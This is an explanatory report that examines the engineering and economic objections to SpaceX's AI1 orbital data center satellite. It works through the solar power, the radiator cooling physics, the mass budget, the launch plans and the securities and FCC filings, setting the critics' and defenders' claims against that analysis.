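# Engineering and Economic Objections to SpaceX's AI1 Orbital Data Centers

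## What AI1 is and what its critics said in June 2026

AI1 is a design for a satellite that carries computer chips for artificial intelligence. SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that Elon Musk runs, showed it on 8 June 2026. Each satellite holds about as much computing equipment as one cabinet in a data center on the ground, draws electricity from solar panels and sheds heat through a radiator. SpaceX intends AI1 to be the first generation of Starmind, a constellation of up to one million orbital data center satellites. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licensed the constellation in November 2026, but as of early December 2026, no AI1 has flown.

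### Why a company would put a data center in orbit

A data center is a building full of computers that do work for people elsewhere. Operators buy AI hardware by the rack, a cabinet in which dozens of chips share power, cooling and fast connections. AI companies use these racks for training and inference. Training makes a model by running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, which can occupy thousands of chips for months. Inference runs the finished model to answer a request. In both cases, the chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so the operator needs a large power supply and a way to remove nearly as much energy as heat. On the ground, that requires land, a grid connection and, in many designs, water.

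SpaceX made its case for putting data centers in orbit in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of the document that a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares. US electricity generation grew by only 0.1% a year between 2008 and 2023, and by less than 3% a year between 2023 and 2025, while AI companies wanted far more. A new 100-megawatt data center takes about two years to bring online, according to an industry benchmark that SpaceX cites. SpaceX says solar panels in orbit can yield more than five times as much energy per unit of area as panels on the ground, because they face the sun continuously with no air in between. The property research firm JLL accepted much of this in a June report. It wrote that orbital power comes "without grid interconnection, backup generation, or terrestrial permitting constraints", as quoted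 in Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026). Axios also pointed to growing protests against data centers on the ground.

Free sunlight reduces only part of the cost, though. In the same prospectus, SpaceX treats the cost of AI output as a function of the model, the computing hardware and the energy. In orbit the running cost of energy is low, but SpaceX still has to buy or make the chips, and it also has to pay to launch them.

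### The satellite part by part

Musk presented AI1 in a 30-minute video on his social network X, along with a rendering that listed its specifications, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Shows Detailed Design of AI Data Center Satellite* (2026). SpaceX's promotional web page *Starmind* also gives the main specifications: a height of 20 m, a wingspan of 70 m, computing power of 150 kW at peak and 120 kW on average, and 70 kW per ton. The last figure implies a mass of about 2.1 tons if it is based on peak power, or 1.7 tons if it is based on average power.

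Musk compared the power draw of AI1's payload, its chips, to that of one rack of Nvidia's GB300 system, which holds 72 of the company's AI processors and draws around 140 kW on the ground, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft spans wider than a Boeing*. The comparison is approximate, because a satellite that averages 120 kW could not run such a rack continuously at full power. SpaceX has kept the compute section interchangeable so that any manufacturer can supply it. According to TechSpot (2026), SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said that the first satellites will carry Nvidia hardware and that later ones should use radiation-hardened chips from Terafab, a semiconductor project with Tesla and Intel.

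Solar panels make up most of the wingspan, which slightly exceeds that of a Boeing 747-8. BGR's *SpaceX's First-Ever Orbital Data Center Is Coming With A Powerful Payload* gives the array's output as 150 kW, at 250 watts per square meter, which works out to 600 square meters of panel. Sunlight above the atmosphere carries about 1,360 watts per square meter, so the array would need to convert a little under a fifth of it into electricity, a modest demand on the technology. But the array's rated output only equals the computing peak, and pumps, lasers and thrusters need power too, so the peaks are presumably short and draw on batteries.

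AI1 also needs a radiator, because it has no surrounding air or water to carry heat away as a rack on Earth does. It pumps a liquid past the hot electronics and out to panels that give off the heat as infrared light. Tom's Hardware lists up to 110 square meters of deployable panels, with redundant pumping loops in case one fails and shielding against micrometeoroids, which could puncture a coolant line. Whether 110 square meters is enough depends mainly on how hot the panels run.

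AI1 would fly at about 600 km, in low Earth orbit, which extends to roughly 2,000 km above the ground. Its orbit is sun-synchronous, meaning that it passes near the poles and turns slowly through the year to keep a fixed angle to the sun. Smith (2026) explains in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* that satellites in the dawn-dusk version cross the equator at about 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. local time. They follow the line between day and night and almost never enter the Earth's shadow.

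Not all Starmind satellites would be in constant sunlight. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), a reply to objectors at the FCC, includes a sample layout of 998,240 satellites, half of them in orbits tilted only about 30 degrees from the equator. At the layout's altitudes, 686 km and up, these satellites pass through Earth's shadow on every orbit. The Starmind page's heading "It's always sunny in space" therefore fits AI1's own orbit and about half of the constellation in SpaceX's March layout.

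The last major part is the laser links, which carry data between satellites. AI1 uses them to connect to Starlink, SpaceX's internet network of some 9,600 satellites, and keeps radio for backup and control. According to TechSpot, Ian Dahl, SpaceX's director of satellite engineering, called AI1 simpler than a Starlink satellite because it doesn't need the large antennas that serve customers on the ground. Its communications equipment is simpler, but AI1 also has to cool a 150 kW computer, which a Starlink satellite does not.

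### One request, up and back

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to summarize a contract, and the operator has assigned the job to an AI1. The text travels over the internet to a Starlink ground station, which sends it by radio to a Starlink satellite. Starlink satellites then relay it by laser to the AI1. The chips, which already hold the model in memory, run inference on the contract using power from the panels, while the pumps move the heat to the radiator. The summary returns by laser to Starlink, then by radio to a ground station, and on to the user. SpaceX described the downward half of this route in its license application, which the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes.

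SpaceX gives inference as an example of the work it intends AI1 to do. Summarizing a contract, for instance, involves very little data, and a model that fits in one rack can do it without exchanging data with another satellite. Training a large model is harder with this design because thousands of chips have to exchange results continually, and each AI1 carries only one rack's worth.

At 120 kW each, more than 8,000 AI1s would equal one gigawatt, roughly the combined capacity of SpaceX's existing AI data centers in and around Memphis. A million would total 120 gigawatts, the figure in Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026).

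### From application to license

- **30 January 2026.** SpaceX applies to the FCC for permission to operate up to one million data center satellites at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 km.
- **20 May.** SpaceX publicly files its Form S-1, as Fortune (2026) reported, and so opens the way to a share sale.
- **8 June.** Musk shows AI1.
- **12 June.** Date set for the first day of trading, with pricing the day before, at a target valuation near $1.75 trillion.
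- **25 November.** The FCC grants the license, with a first deadline of one satellite by November 2033.

The public first saw the design three days before SpaceX was due to price its shares. TechSpot called the presentation "as much an IPO pitch as a technical roadmap".

### What weight SpaceX's statements bear

SpaceX has described its orbital data centers to three audiences, under different rules for each. The video and the website are promotional material for the public, and they are also the source of AI1's numbers. Ars Technica notes that the scope of the individual satellites was largely unknown before the June video. The figures are specific enough to check against physics, but they are best read as design targets because SpaceX has not shown a flown satellite that meets them.

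The securities filing deserves more weight than the website, because US law lets investors sue over material falsehoods in a registration statement and requires the company to set out its risks. SpaceX still promotes itself in the filing, calling itself the "only company capable of building orbital AI compute at scale". But it also warns in the prospectus of "unproven technologies" and of initiatives that may never become commercially viable, while its website refers to "proven technology". SpaceX states in the prospectus that the website is not part of that document, so the promotional page does not carry the same legal weight.

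The FCC can penalize applicants for misleading it, and rivals can respond to their filings. SpaceX's filings are therefore good evidence of where it means to fly, which frequencies it will use and how it plans to avoid collisions, but poor evidence that AI1 will work as a computer. SpaceX told the agency that it would operate different versions of the hardware, so the license does not certify any one design. The FCC's order, quoted in David (2026), *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation*, granted the license to let SpaceX "pioneer emergent technology". According to Canales (2026), *Starmind*, the agency said that judging the commercial viability of orbital data centers was not its role.

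SpaceX's deployment schedule differs between its public statements and its filings. Its website says production and deployment of thousands of satellites will begin "as soon as late 2027", while in its prospectus the company expects to begin deployment "as early as 2028". It also asked the FCC to exempt it from deployment deadlines altogether.

### Critics and defenders

Even if AI1 works as designed, it needs customers, and the easiest to win may be the owners of other satellites. A satellite that photographs Earth produces far more data than its owner wants to send down, and a computer nearby in orbit could pick out the useful part. That would be a real business, but a much smaller one than the "AI compute for Earth" that SpaceX advertises. Orbital computing could therefore succeed technically even if Starmind found too few customers for anything like a million satellites.

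Most of the criticism concerned the hardware. Ariel Ekblaw, co-founder of Rendezvous Robotics, which develops self-assembling structures for orbit, told an Axios conference in early June that the servers would be "little volcanoes" whose heat is very hard to remove. She expected to see computing spread across Starlink satellites within five years and purpose-built installations perhaps within ten. Axios also cited launch costs and the difficulty of maintaining and upgrading machines that no technician can visit. In an interview with Scientific American, an expert named Lee cited radiation, the mass of the radiators and the need to replace chips every five to six years.

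JLL's reservation was that space is better suited to energy-hungry tasks that can wait, such as training, than to real-time computing, which it expected to stay on the ground. This is nearly the reverse of SpaceX's plan. JLL was thinking about delay, but the one-rack design makes the connections between satellites the tighter limit. Delay also matters less for a chatbot than JLL's distinction suggests. Light covers 600 km in two milliseconds, and even a longer route through Starlink takes little time compared with the seconds a model may take to generate an answer.

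The harshest criticism predates AI1. IBM recounts that Sam Altman, who heads the rival AI company OpenAI, had called orbital data centers "ridiculous", and that the research firm Gartner wrote of "peak insanity" and expected practical uses only after decades, if ever. Amazon's satellite business and the satellite operator Viasat, both competitors of SpaceX, petitioned the FCC to refuse the license, as did the American Astronomical Society, which is not a competitor. After the FCC rejected the petitions, Canales, an industry analyst who once worked at Viasat, predicted a pilot fleet at most.

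Most of the defenders have a stake as well. Musk said in March that AI computing might become cheaper in space than on the ground in "only two or three years". Jeff Bezos, whose rocket company Blue Origin has applied to launch more than 50,000 data center satellites, estimates 10 to 20 years for gigawatt-scale facilities. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Philip Johnston's startup, Starcloud, has put an Nvidia H100 chip in orbit and run a Google AI model on it. That experiment showed that a modern AI chip can work in space, but on a far smaller scale than AI1. Starcloud's second spacecraft was to generate about 8 kW, a fifteenth of AI1's average. Will Marshall's company Planet is building prototype satellites with Google for launch in early 2027. Marshall called orbital data centers "an idea whose time has come" but conceded that it is debatable when they will become cheaper.

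Critics most readily objected that the data centers would be hard to cool, and Musk responded by citing SpaceX's experience with thousands of Starlink satellites. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* offers a more detailed defense, finding cooling "more tractable than commonly assumed". Its defense relies on lightweight carbon-fiber radiators that could shed 13 to 28 times as much heat per kilogram as those of the International Space Station era. Engineers have demonstrated the material in prototype panels, but nobody has deployed such a radiator at the size an orbital data center would need.

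## Getting rid of heat in a vacuum

The 120 kW that AI1's chips draw on average has to leave the satellite as heat. A processor works by charging and discharging billions of tiny transistors and wires, and their resistance turns the current's energy into heat. The computation stores none of the energy. A little leaves in the laser beams that carry the answers, but *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, treats that amount as negligible.

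AI1 has no air or water around it to carry that heat away. A vacuum insulates, as in the wall of a thermos. Ekblaw told the Axios conference that space is not cold in the way most people imagine. A spacecraft can cool itself for a while by boiling a liquid and venting the vapor, but to lose 120 kW that way, AI1 would have to boil about 4.6 tons of water a day, more than twice its own mass. Only radiation, the infrared light that every warm surface gives off, can remove the heat indefinitely.

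### The radiation law applied to AI1

The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power that a surface radiates:

P = εσAT⁴

Here P is the power in watts, A is the area of the surface in square meters, and T is its temperature in kelvins, which count up from absolute zero (0 °C is 273 K). The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity, ε, is the fraction of a perfect radiator's output that the surface emits at the same temperature, and good radiator coatings reach about 0.9. Because P depends on the fourth power of T, a modest rise in temperature greatly reduces the area needed to radiate the same power. In Turyshev's example, warming a radiator from 350 K to 385 K (77 °C to 112 °C) cuts that area by almost a third.

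AI1's radiator temperature can be estimated from the power and radiator area SpaceX has given, assuming for now that the emissivity is 0.9 and the panel absorbs nothing from its surroundings. A flat panel of 110 square meters that radiates from both faces has a radiating area of 220 square meters, so at 120 kW each square meter has to shed 545 watts. Dividing by ε and σ gives a T⁴ of 1.07 × 10¹⁰ K⁴, so T is about 322 K, or 48 °C. At the 150 kW peak, the surface averages 67 °C. If 110 square meters is instead the total for both faces, each square meter has to shed twice as much heat, and the temperatures rise to 109 °C and 131 °C.

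The radiator's listed area of 110 square meters could count one face or both. Neither Tom's Hardware nor Notebookcheck's *SpaceX lists AI1 satellite cooling specs for Starmind data center in space*, which took the same figure from SpaceX's website in July, says which. The anonymous article *The Math Behind SpaceX's AI1* calculates that the radiator would reach about 134 °C at peak power and presents this as a hard thermodynamic limit. It calls the radiator dual-sided but enters 110 square meters into the formula only once. If each face has 110 square meters, the same calculation gives a little under 70 °C.

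The two-sided reading is much more likely, because a flat panel edge-on to the sun has two usable faces and a designer would have little reason to leave one unused. The first satellites are also supposed to carry Nvidia hardware, which could not run on coolant at 109 °C.

### Absorbed heat and the temperature of the chips

A real panel also absorbs heat. If one face of AI1's radiator pointed at the sun and its white coating absorbed a fifth of the light, the panel would run about 18 °C hotter at average power. The usual remedy is to put the radiator on the shaded side of the spacecraft, which is easy for AI1 because its orbit keeps a fixed angle to the sun. SpaceX's filing relies on this arrangement, according to the news site SpaceWar. SpaceWar calls the company's account incomplete but not false, because shade doesn't raise the limit on how much heat each square meter can radiate.

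The Earth is harder to avoid because it gives off infrared light of its own. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) calculates that at 600 km this light adds about 34 watts per square meter to the shaded back of a panel that faces the sun. AI1's radiator should absorb a similar amount on each face if it stands edge-on to the Earth, and several times as much on any face that points straight down. Other parts of the satellite also block some of the radiator's view of empty space. In a worked example, Turyshev cuts the radiated power by 15% to account for this. The table adds these two effects to the ideal case.

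| Average surface temperature | Both faces of 110 m², 120 kW | Both faces of 110 m², 150 kW | 110 m² in total, 120 kW | 110 m² in total, 150 kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal case | 48 °C | 67 °C | 109 °C | 131 °C |
| With Earth's infrared | 53 °C | 71 °C | 112 °C | 134 °C |
| With Earth's infrared and a partly blocked view | 67 °C | 85 °C | 128 °C | 151 °C |

These figures include only the heat from the chips. Power converters, pumps and lasers also produce heat. If they added 10%, and all the heat went through the same radiator, the panel would run about 7 °C hotter at average power.

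The chips are always hotter than the panel because heat flows only from hot to cold. Heat passes from the silicon through the chip's package into a metal cold plate, then into the coolant, which carries it around the loop to the panel, and the temperature drops at every step. Gaalema and colleagues report that Nvidia's published operating conditions for Rubin, the generation of processors after the GB300's, are based on coolant at 45 °C. They estimate that the silicon then runs at 85 to 90 °C, and that the coolant could be as warm as 60 °C before the chip would have to slow down to stay below Nvidia's limit of 105 °C.

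If coolant leaves AI1's radiator at 45 °C and returns from the chips at 55 °C, it averages 50 °C inside the panel, and the panel's surface is perhaps 2 °C cooler. The resulting 48 °C matches the ideal case, so SpaceX seems to have sized the radiator for ordinary data center coolant under ideal conditions. At that temperature, the radiator's two faces could shed about 112 kW after accounting for Earth's infrared. If the coolant left the radiator at 60 °C instead, they could shed about 136 kW, or 114 kW if their view of space were partly blocked.

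AI1's average power of 120 kW is therefore possible with current Nvidia chips, but only if the coolant is warmer than 45 °C and the radiator has a nearly clear view of space. On these assumptions, the radiator could not sustain the 150 kW peak. Short peaks would be manageable because the metal and coolant take time to warm up, but the chips would have to slow down during long ones.

Warmer coolant makes chips less efficient, because hot transistors leak more current. In the model that Gaalema and colleagues used, raising the coolant temperature from 45 °C to 60 °C increases the energy a chip needs per token (the fragment of a word that a language model produces at each step) by 29% and lowers its clock speed by 14%. They extrapolated these rough figures from a single published operating point, and they are proposing a rival design with cool radiators. But even half that loss of performance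 would noticeably reduce the output that SpaceX hopes to sell.

SpaceX plans to build a chip called D3 that would run hotter so that the radiator can weigh less, according to steve.blog's *Terafab launch on the moon* (2026), an account of a presentation Musk gave in March. This would ease the cooling limit on later satellites, though the heat could shorten the chips' lifetime. It wouldn't help the first satellites if they carry Nvidia processors.

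Another option is a heat pump, which uses electricity to move heat from a cool place to a hotter one, as a refrigerator does. The trade publication SatNews (2026) predicts that the industry will move toward heat pumps built for space by 2027. At half the ideal efficiency, a pump that took in heat at 45 °C and fed a radiator at 85 °C might use electricity equal to a quarter of the heat it moved. The radiator would give off 60% more heat per square meter than one at 45 °C, but it would also have to shed the heat from the pump's electricity, so its area would shrink by only about a fifth. The satellite would also need a larger solar array to power the pump, which makes a heat pump look like a poor choice for AI1.

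### The critics' figures at AI1's size

Many of the enormous radiators cited in this debate are for installations far larger than AI1. *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk* (Tokos, 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, reports that by some scientists' calculations a single orbital data center would need 2.15 million square feet of radiators. That is about 200,000 square meters, or 1,800 times the area of AI1's panel. Tokos doesn't give the power of the data center, and without it we can't tell from the radiator area whether the cooling would work.

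The power can be estimated from other figures. Turyshev's base case needs 2,500 square meters of radiator per megawatt of computing, so the 2.15 million square feet that Tokos cites would serve 80 MW. SatNews gives a more favorable figure of about 1,200 square meters per megawatt, which would put the power near 170 MW. The radiator would therefore serve between about 670 and 1,400 satellites like AI1 at their average power.

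The SatNews figure is for a panel at 20 °C and matches the radiation law for a perfect surface that radiates from both faces and absorbs no heat. SatNews also quotes an industry white paper's claim that running the panel at 60 °C halves the area needed. The law alone gives a 40% reduction, which approaches half only if the panel absorbs a lot of heat from its surroundings.

*Why Modern AI Racks Would Struggle in Orbit Today*, an article on the website of Instrumental, a company that sells software to electronics manufacturers, estimates that one rack of about 120 kW would need 300 to 400 square meters of radiator. That is much more than SpaceX's figure for AI1, which has almost the same power. But the article's areas correspond to only 300 to 400 watts per square meter, the output of a surface between about 4 °C and 24 °C with an emissivity of 0.9, and AI1's panel would have to be warmer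 than that. Critics have also cited two football fields of radiator for 10 MW, which, scaled to AI1's power, is not much larger than SpaceX's own figure.

| Estimate | Original figure | Scaled to 150 kW |
|---|---|---|
| Two American football fields | 10,700 m² for 10 MW | 160 m² |
| SatNews, panel at 20 °C | 1,200 m² for 1 MW | 180 m² |
| Turyshev, base case | 2,500 m² for 1 MW | 375 m² |
| Instrumental | 300–400 m² for 120 kW | 375–500 m² |
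| AI1, as SpaceX describes it | 110 m² of panel, or 220 m² counting both faces | the same |

The rows are not strictly comparable, since some give panel area and others give radiating surface area. When measured the same way, AI1's radiator is smaller than all of these estimates by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.3. Its higher temperature explains much of the difference, and the rest depends on how little heat the panel absorbs.

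A radiator can also run colder if it is spread over a larger area. Gaalema and colleagues propose a satellite made of thousands of small panels, each with solar cells on the front, a processor in the middle and a radiator on the back. A vapor chamber, a flat sealed box in which water evaporates at the chip and condenses elsewhere, spreads the heat across each panel without a pump. Under nearly ideal assumptions, they calculate a back temperature below 24 °C at an altitude of 600 km. If the whole back of AI1's 600-square-meter solar array could serve as a radiator, insulated from the hot cells in front, it could shed 150 kW at around 0 °C. But this design splits the rack into thousands of pieces and needs custom parts throughout. SpaceX chose instead to keep the chips together and pump their heat to a small, hot panel.

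### The space station's cooling record

The usual comparison is with the International Space Station. Tom's Hardware, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the station's main external cooling system rejects about 70 kW through 422 square meters of radiator, or 166 watts per square meter of panel. AI1 would have to reject about 1,090 watts per square meter at average power, 6.6 times as much. At the station's rate, AI1 would need roughly 720 square meters of radiator for its average load and 900 for its peak.

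Temperature explains only part of the difference. The station's ammonia coolant runs a few degrees above 0 °C because the system has to keep cabins and equipment near room temperature. A surface at 48 °C radiates about twice as much heat as one at 0 °C. The remaining factor of more than three has to come from AI1's simpler surroundings. The station's modules and solar arrays block part of its radiators' view of space, its orbit carries it in and out of sunlight, and its designers allowed for bad conditions and aging. AI1 has a better orbit and no crew to protect, but SpaceX is also counting on much less margin.

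Some of the station's radiators shed twice as much heat per square meter as its main system. Powell, in *The (Un)Feasibility of Space Data Centres*, an article for the Australian science center Scitech, describes these radiators as 13.6 meters long and able to shed 14 kW each. Powell calculates that a 1 MW data center would need 70 of them, enough to cover seven basketball courts. Each one therefore has about 42 square meters of panel and sheds about 330 watts per square meter. AI1 would need about nine of them at average power and eleven at peak, which is a lot of hardware for one rack but clearly something engineers can build.

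The station's record on reliability is more troubling. In 2010 a pump failure shut down half of the external cooling, and astronauts needed three spacewalks to replace the pump. In May 2013 the crew saw flakes of frozen ammonia drifting from a leak in the cooling loop of a solar power channel. Two days later, two astronauts went out and replaced a pump unit. The station has kept working for more than two decades despite such faults, largely because astronauts could go outside with spare parts, which nobody will do for an AI1.

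### Pumps, hinges and punctures

The flow rate AI1's cooling loop needs is the heat divided by the coolant's heat capacity and by the allowed temperature rise. If the coolant is ammonia, which TechSpot considers more plausible than water, removing 120 kW with a 10 °C rise means pumping about 2.4 kilograms per second. Ammonia stays liquid far below 0 °C, so it wouldn't freeze in the pipes if the computer shut down. But at 50 °C it needs about 20 times atmospheric pressure to remain liquid, and every seal has to withstand that pressure.

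A smaller temperature rise in the coolant would keep the chips cooler but require a faster flow. Turyshev points out that pressure losses generally increase with flow, so pumping power grows faster than the flow. A coolant that boils at the chip and condenses in the radiator can carry the same heat with less liquid, but the system is more complicated.

The radiator also has to fold up for launch. A solar panel needs only wires across its hinge, but a liquid radiator needs flexible hoses or rotating joints that stay leak-tight through launch vibration, unfolding and years of use. SatNews similarly contrasts thin, flexible solar panels with radiators that have plumbing inside. SpaceX has released an image of AI1's deployable radiator, but it has not reported how many joints the coolant loop has or how long they have run in tests.

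Micrometeoroids and debris too small to track and avoid can also puncture a coolant channel. Turyshev gives the probability that a radiator has no punctures as exp(−φAt), where φ is the number of punctures per square meter per year, A is the exposed area and t is the time in orbit in years. The puncture rate depends on the orbit, the shielding and the construction of the panel. At an illustrative rate of one puncture a year for every 10,000 square meters, an AI1 with 110 exposed square meters would have about a 5% chance of at least one puncture in five years. That may be acceptable for a single satellite, but more than 400 of the roughly 8,000 satellites needed for a gigawatt would leak in that time.

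If the whole radiator is a single coolant circuit, a hole the width of a pinhead can drain it and end the satellite's working life. Turyshev therefore considers it necessary to divide megawatt-scale radiators into sections that valves can isolate, and notes that the valves, sensors and duplicate structure add weight. AI1 is smaller, but the same reasoning applies because nobody can repair the fleet.

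AI1's redundant loops and shielding address part of this objection, but SpaceX has not disclosed whether the loops share the same panels. If two loops run side by side through the whole radiator, either could carry most of the heat after the other failed. If each loop serves only half the panel, a leak in one would leave 110 square meters of radiating surface. The satellite could then shed at most about 68 kW with 60 °C coolant, so it would keep running with roughly half its computing power.

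### SpaceX's cooling claims

SpaceX says on its Starmind page that the satellites "reduce cooling power overhead by an order of magnitude" because they need no chillers, cooling towers or fans. It gives no figures for either side of the comparison, but Turyshev's formula for pumping power allows a rough check. Assuming the ammonia flow above, a pressure loss of two atmospheres and a 50% efficient pump, AI1 would use about 1.7 kW for pumping, or 1.4% of its average computing power.

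For the claim to hold, a data center on the ground would have to use around 14% as much power for cooling as for computing. Many older sites use more than that. Reported total overheads at the most efficient large sites are around 10%, of which cooling is only a part, and racks that accept 45 °C coolant make chillers unnecessary in most climates. Gaalema and colleagues report a comparison even more favorable to orbit from Sophia Space, a startup developing flat tiles that combine solar cells, chips and radiators. Sophia puts the share of power that reaches the computers at 92% in orbit, against 50 to 60% on the ground. The ground figure describes an inefficient data center, whereas AI1's real competitors are the newest ones.

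SpaceX's claim is thus fair when the comparison is with an old data center, but exaggerated when it is with a good one. The claim also covers only the electricity that cooling equipment uses. It excludes the radiator, which is AI1's main cooling expense, and the efficiency that chips lose when they run on warmer coolant. If the estimate by Gaalema and colleagues is even roughly right, raising the coolant temperature from 45 °C to 60 °C would add more to energy use than a good data center uses for all its cooling.

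The company's other argument is its experience with Starlink. According to Tom's Hardware, Musk told SpaceNews in March that it was "safe to say SpaceX knows how to do heat rejection in space". SpaceX has kept electronics within their temperature limits on more satellites than any other company has, and TechSpot reports that AI1 borrows its thermal management from Starlink V3, the next and much larger model. But Gaalema and colleagues estimate that a V3's solar array produces about 60 kW, so AI1's peak load is two and a half times as large, and nearly all of it is concentrated in one rack. SpaceX's long record with smaller satellites is good evidence that it can choose coatings and manage heat in orbit, but weaker evidence that a 110-square-meter liquid radiator will unfold properly and hold its coolant for five years.

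A two-sided panel of the size SpaceX describes can shed 120 kW at a temperature that current chips can just about tolerate, so the cooling objection does not show that AI1 is impossible. The objection still has merit because AI1 has little thermal margin, a larger radiator would add to the mass that SpaceX has to launch, and a leak would be permanent. Notebookcheck reports that the first prototypes should fly in early 2027. Coolant temperatures measured on one of them after some weeks at a steady 120 kW would be better evidence than any of these estimates.

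## The satellite's weight and the number of launches needed

SpaceX has little weight to spare for a larger radiator. If its figure of 70 kW per ton refers to peak power, the satellite would weigh 2.14 tons, or 14.3 kg per kilowatt at peak and 17.9 kg per kilowatt on average. If the figure refers to average power, the satellite would weigh only 1.71 tons. SpaceX has not published the weights of the parts, but rough estimates show that either total would be hard to meet.

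### The computer and the solar array

An Nvidia GB200 rack, which has the same general layout as the GB300, weighs about 1.36 tons, nearly two-thirds of AI1's implied mass. A satellite could save some of this weight by leaving out the steel cabinet, the rails that let technicians slide out the trays, and the power supplies that convert alternating current from the grid. But the remaining parts would need bracing against the vibration of launch.

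On its second-quarter earnings call in August, SpaceX (2026) said that the satellite would carry "essentially an optimized Vera Rubin NVL72", the 72-processor rack that follows the GB300. Musk called the new layout "a radical simplification" of the normal rack and expected to use it on the ground as well, but he didn't give its weight.

The newer chips also draw more power. Gaalema and colleagues put the rated power of one Rubin processor at 1,800 watts, so 72 of them would draw about 130 kW, not counting the rack's other electronics. AI1's average of 120 kW would therefore not be enough to run this rack at full power either.

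The solar array is an even larger problem. BGR's figure of 250 watts per square meter is close to the 239 watts that Gaalema and colleagues estimate for Starlink V3, which they assume uses silicon cells with 18% efficiency. SpaceX seems to have chosen inexpensive silicon for AI1 over the more efficient gallium arsenide cells on the space station's newer arrays. Gaalema and colleagues also list 61.5 watts per kilogram for the station's roll-out arrays and an estimated 50 for Starlink V3. AI1's array alone would weigh 2.4 tons at the first value and 3.0 tons at the second, more than the whole satellite is supposed to.

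Some smaller spacecraft have flown lighter arrays that produce about 150 watts per kilogram. At that ratio, AI1's array would weigh 1 ton. Gaalema and colleagues propose about 500 watts per kilogram, or 300 kg for an array of AI1's power. Their cells consist of a very thin layer of perovskite, a crystalline material that absorbs light strongly, on silicon 50 micrometers thick. With a plastic backing and wiring, but no protective layer, the film weighs 0.32 kg per square meter. However, the radiator behind the cells supports them in this design. AI1's solar wings are separate from its radiator, so they need their own booms and hinges, which add weight.

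### A mass budget

The smaller parts also add up. Based on the thicknesses Gaalema and colleagues give, the three main layers of their pumpless radiator weigh about 1.7 kg per square meter. AI1's panel also needs pipes, joints and shielding, so 2.5 kg per square meter is a fairly optimistic guess. Raising the orbit, avoiding debris and deorbiting might require a total speed change of 500 meters per second, for which an efficient electric thruster would use about 45 kg of propellant. The table's allowances for structure, electronics and pumps are also guesses.

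| Part | Today's rack and a station-type array | One way to reach 2.14 tons |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | 1,360 kg | 680 kg |
| Solar array, 150 kW | 2,440 kg | 790 kg |
| Radiator panels, 110 m² | 275 kg | 275 kg |
| Coolant, pumps and pipes | 75 kg | 75 kg |
| Structure, electronics and laser links | 200 kg | 200 kg |
| Thrusters and propellant | 75 kg | 75 kg |
| Batteries | 50 kg | 50 kg |
| Total | 4,475 kg | 2,145 kg |
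| Peak computing power per ton | 34 kW | 70 kW |

To reach 70 kW per ton on this weight budget, SpaceX would have to both halve the weight of the rack and build an array that produces 190 watts per kilogram. That is about three times as much as the space station's roll-out arrays produce and a quarter more than the best smaller ones. Neither step alone looks out of reach for a company that designs its own satellites.

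An ordinary rack would be too heavy, because it would leave only about 110 kg for 600 square meters of solar array. That is 0.18 kg per square meter, which is lighter than the bare film that Gaalema and colleagues describe. It is also hard to believe that SpaceX's figure means 1.71 tons, because even with a rack half the usual weight, the array would have to produce more than 400 watts per kilogram.

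Turyshev's estimates are much higher. In the base case, the solar array, batteries and radiator alone weigh 29.4 kg per kilowatt of computing, and the whole spacecraft weighs 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt. Turyshev counts the power a spacecraft can still deliver at the end of its life, so the fairest comparison uses AI1's average power. On that basis, AI1 weighs 17.9 kg per kilowatt, about a third to a half of Turyshev's estimate for the whole spacecraft.

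The size of the solar array accounts for little of the gap, since Turyshev allows 5.6 square meters of new panel per kilowatt and AI1 has 5.0. The radiators differ more. Turyshev allows 2.5 square meters per kilowatt and AI1 has 0.9, because of the same differences in temperature and margin that separate their cooling estimates. Most of the remaining gap must come from the weight of the parts. The heavier satellite in the table comes to 37 kg per kilowatt of average power, which is within Turyshev's range. Turyshev's figures therefore fairly describe what SpaceX could build from familiar parts, while 70 kW per ton is a target for parts it still has to develop or demonstrate.

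Turyshev also starts with a larger array because solar cells lose output as radiation damages them. If AI1's 150 kW array lost a tenth of its output over five years, it would produce 135 kW. That would still run the chips at their average power, with 15 kW left for everything else, but it could not sustain the peak.

Gaalema and colleagues expect their integrated design to exceed 100 kW per ton. They describe a satellite of 16,000 panels that provides 16 MW and weighs 150 tons, or 9.4 kg per kilowatt. Each panel provides 1 kW and covers 2.9 square meters. Its cells and radiator layers would weigh a little over 6 kg, leaving about 3 kg for the processor, the frame and a share of the thrusters. A GB200 rack, by comparison, weighs about 10 kg per kilowatt. The design suggests that 70 kW per ton is physically possible, but because it uses custom parts, it is not evidence that SpaceX can reach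 that figure with Nvidia's hardware.

### How constant the sunlight is

The budget includes only 50 kg of batteries because AI1 would spend nearly all its time in sunlight. For a circular orbit, the fraction of each circuit that a satellite spends in Earth's shadow is

f = (1/π) arccos[√(h² + 2Rh) / ((R + h) cos β)]

Here h is the altitude, R is Earth's radius of 6,378 km, and β is the angle between the sun's rays and the plane of the orbit. If the expression in square brackets is greater than 1, the satellite never enters the shadow.

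A sun-synchronous dawn-dusk orbit at 600 km can't keep β at the ideal 90°, because the orbit misses the poles by about 8° and Earth's axis tilts by 23.4°. Around one solstice each year the two angles add up, and β falls to 59°. The formula then gives a shadow of about 21 minutes in each 97-minute orbit. An AI1 would pass through shadow on every orbit for about three months of the year and spend around 4% of the year in the dark. Dawn-dusk orbits are free of eclipses only from about 1,400 km up, though Gaalema and colleagues treat them as eclipse-free at 600 km and 1,000 km.

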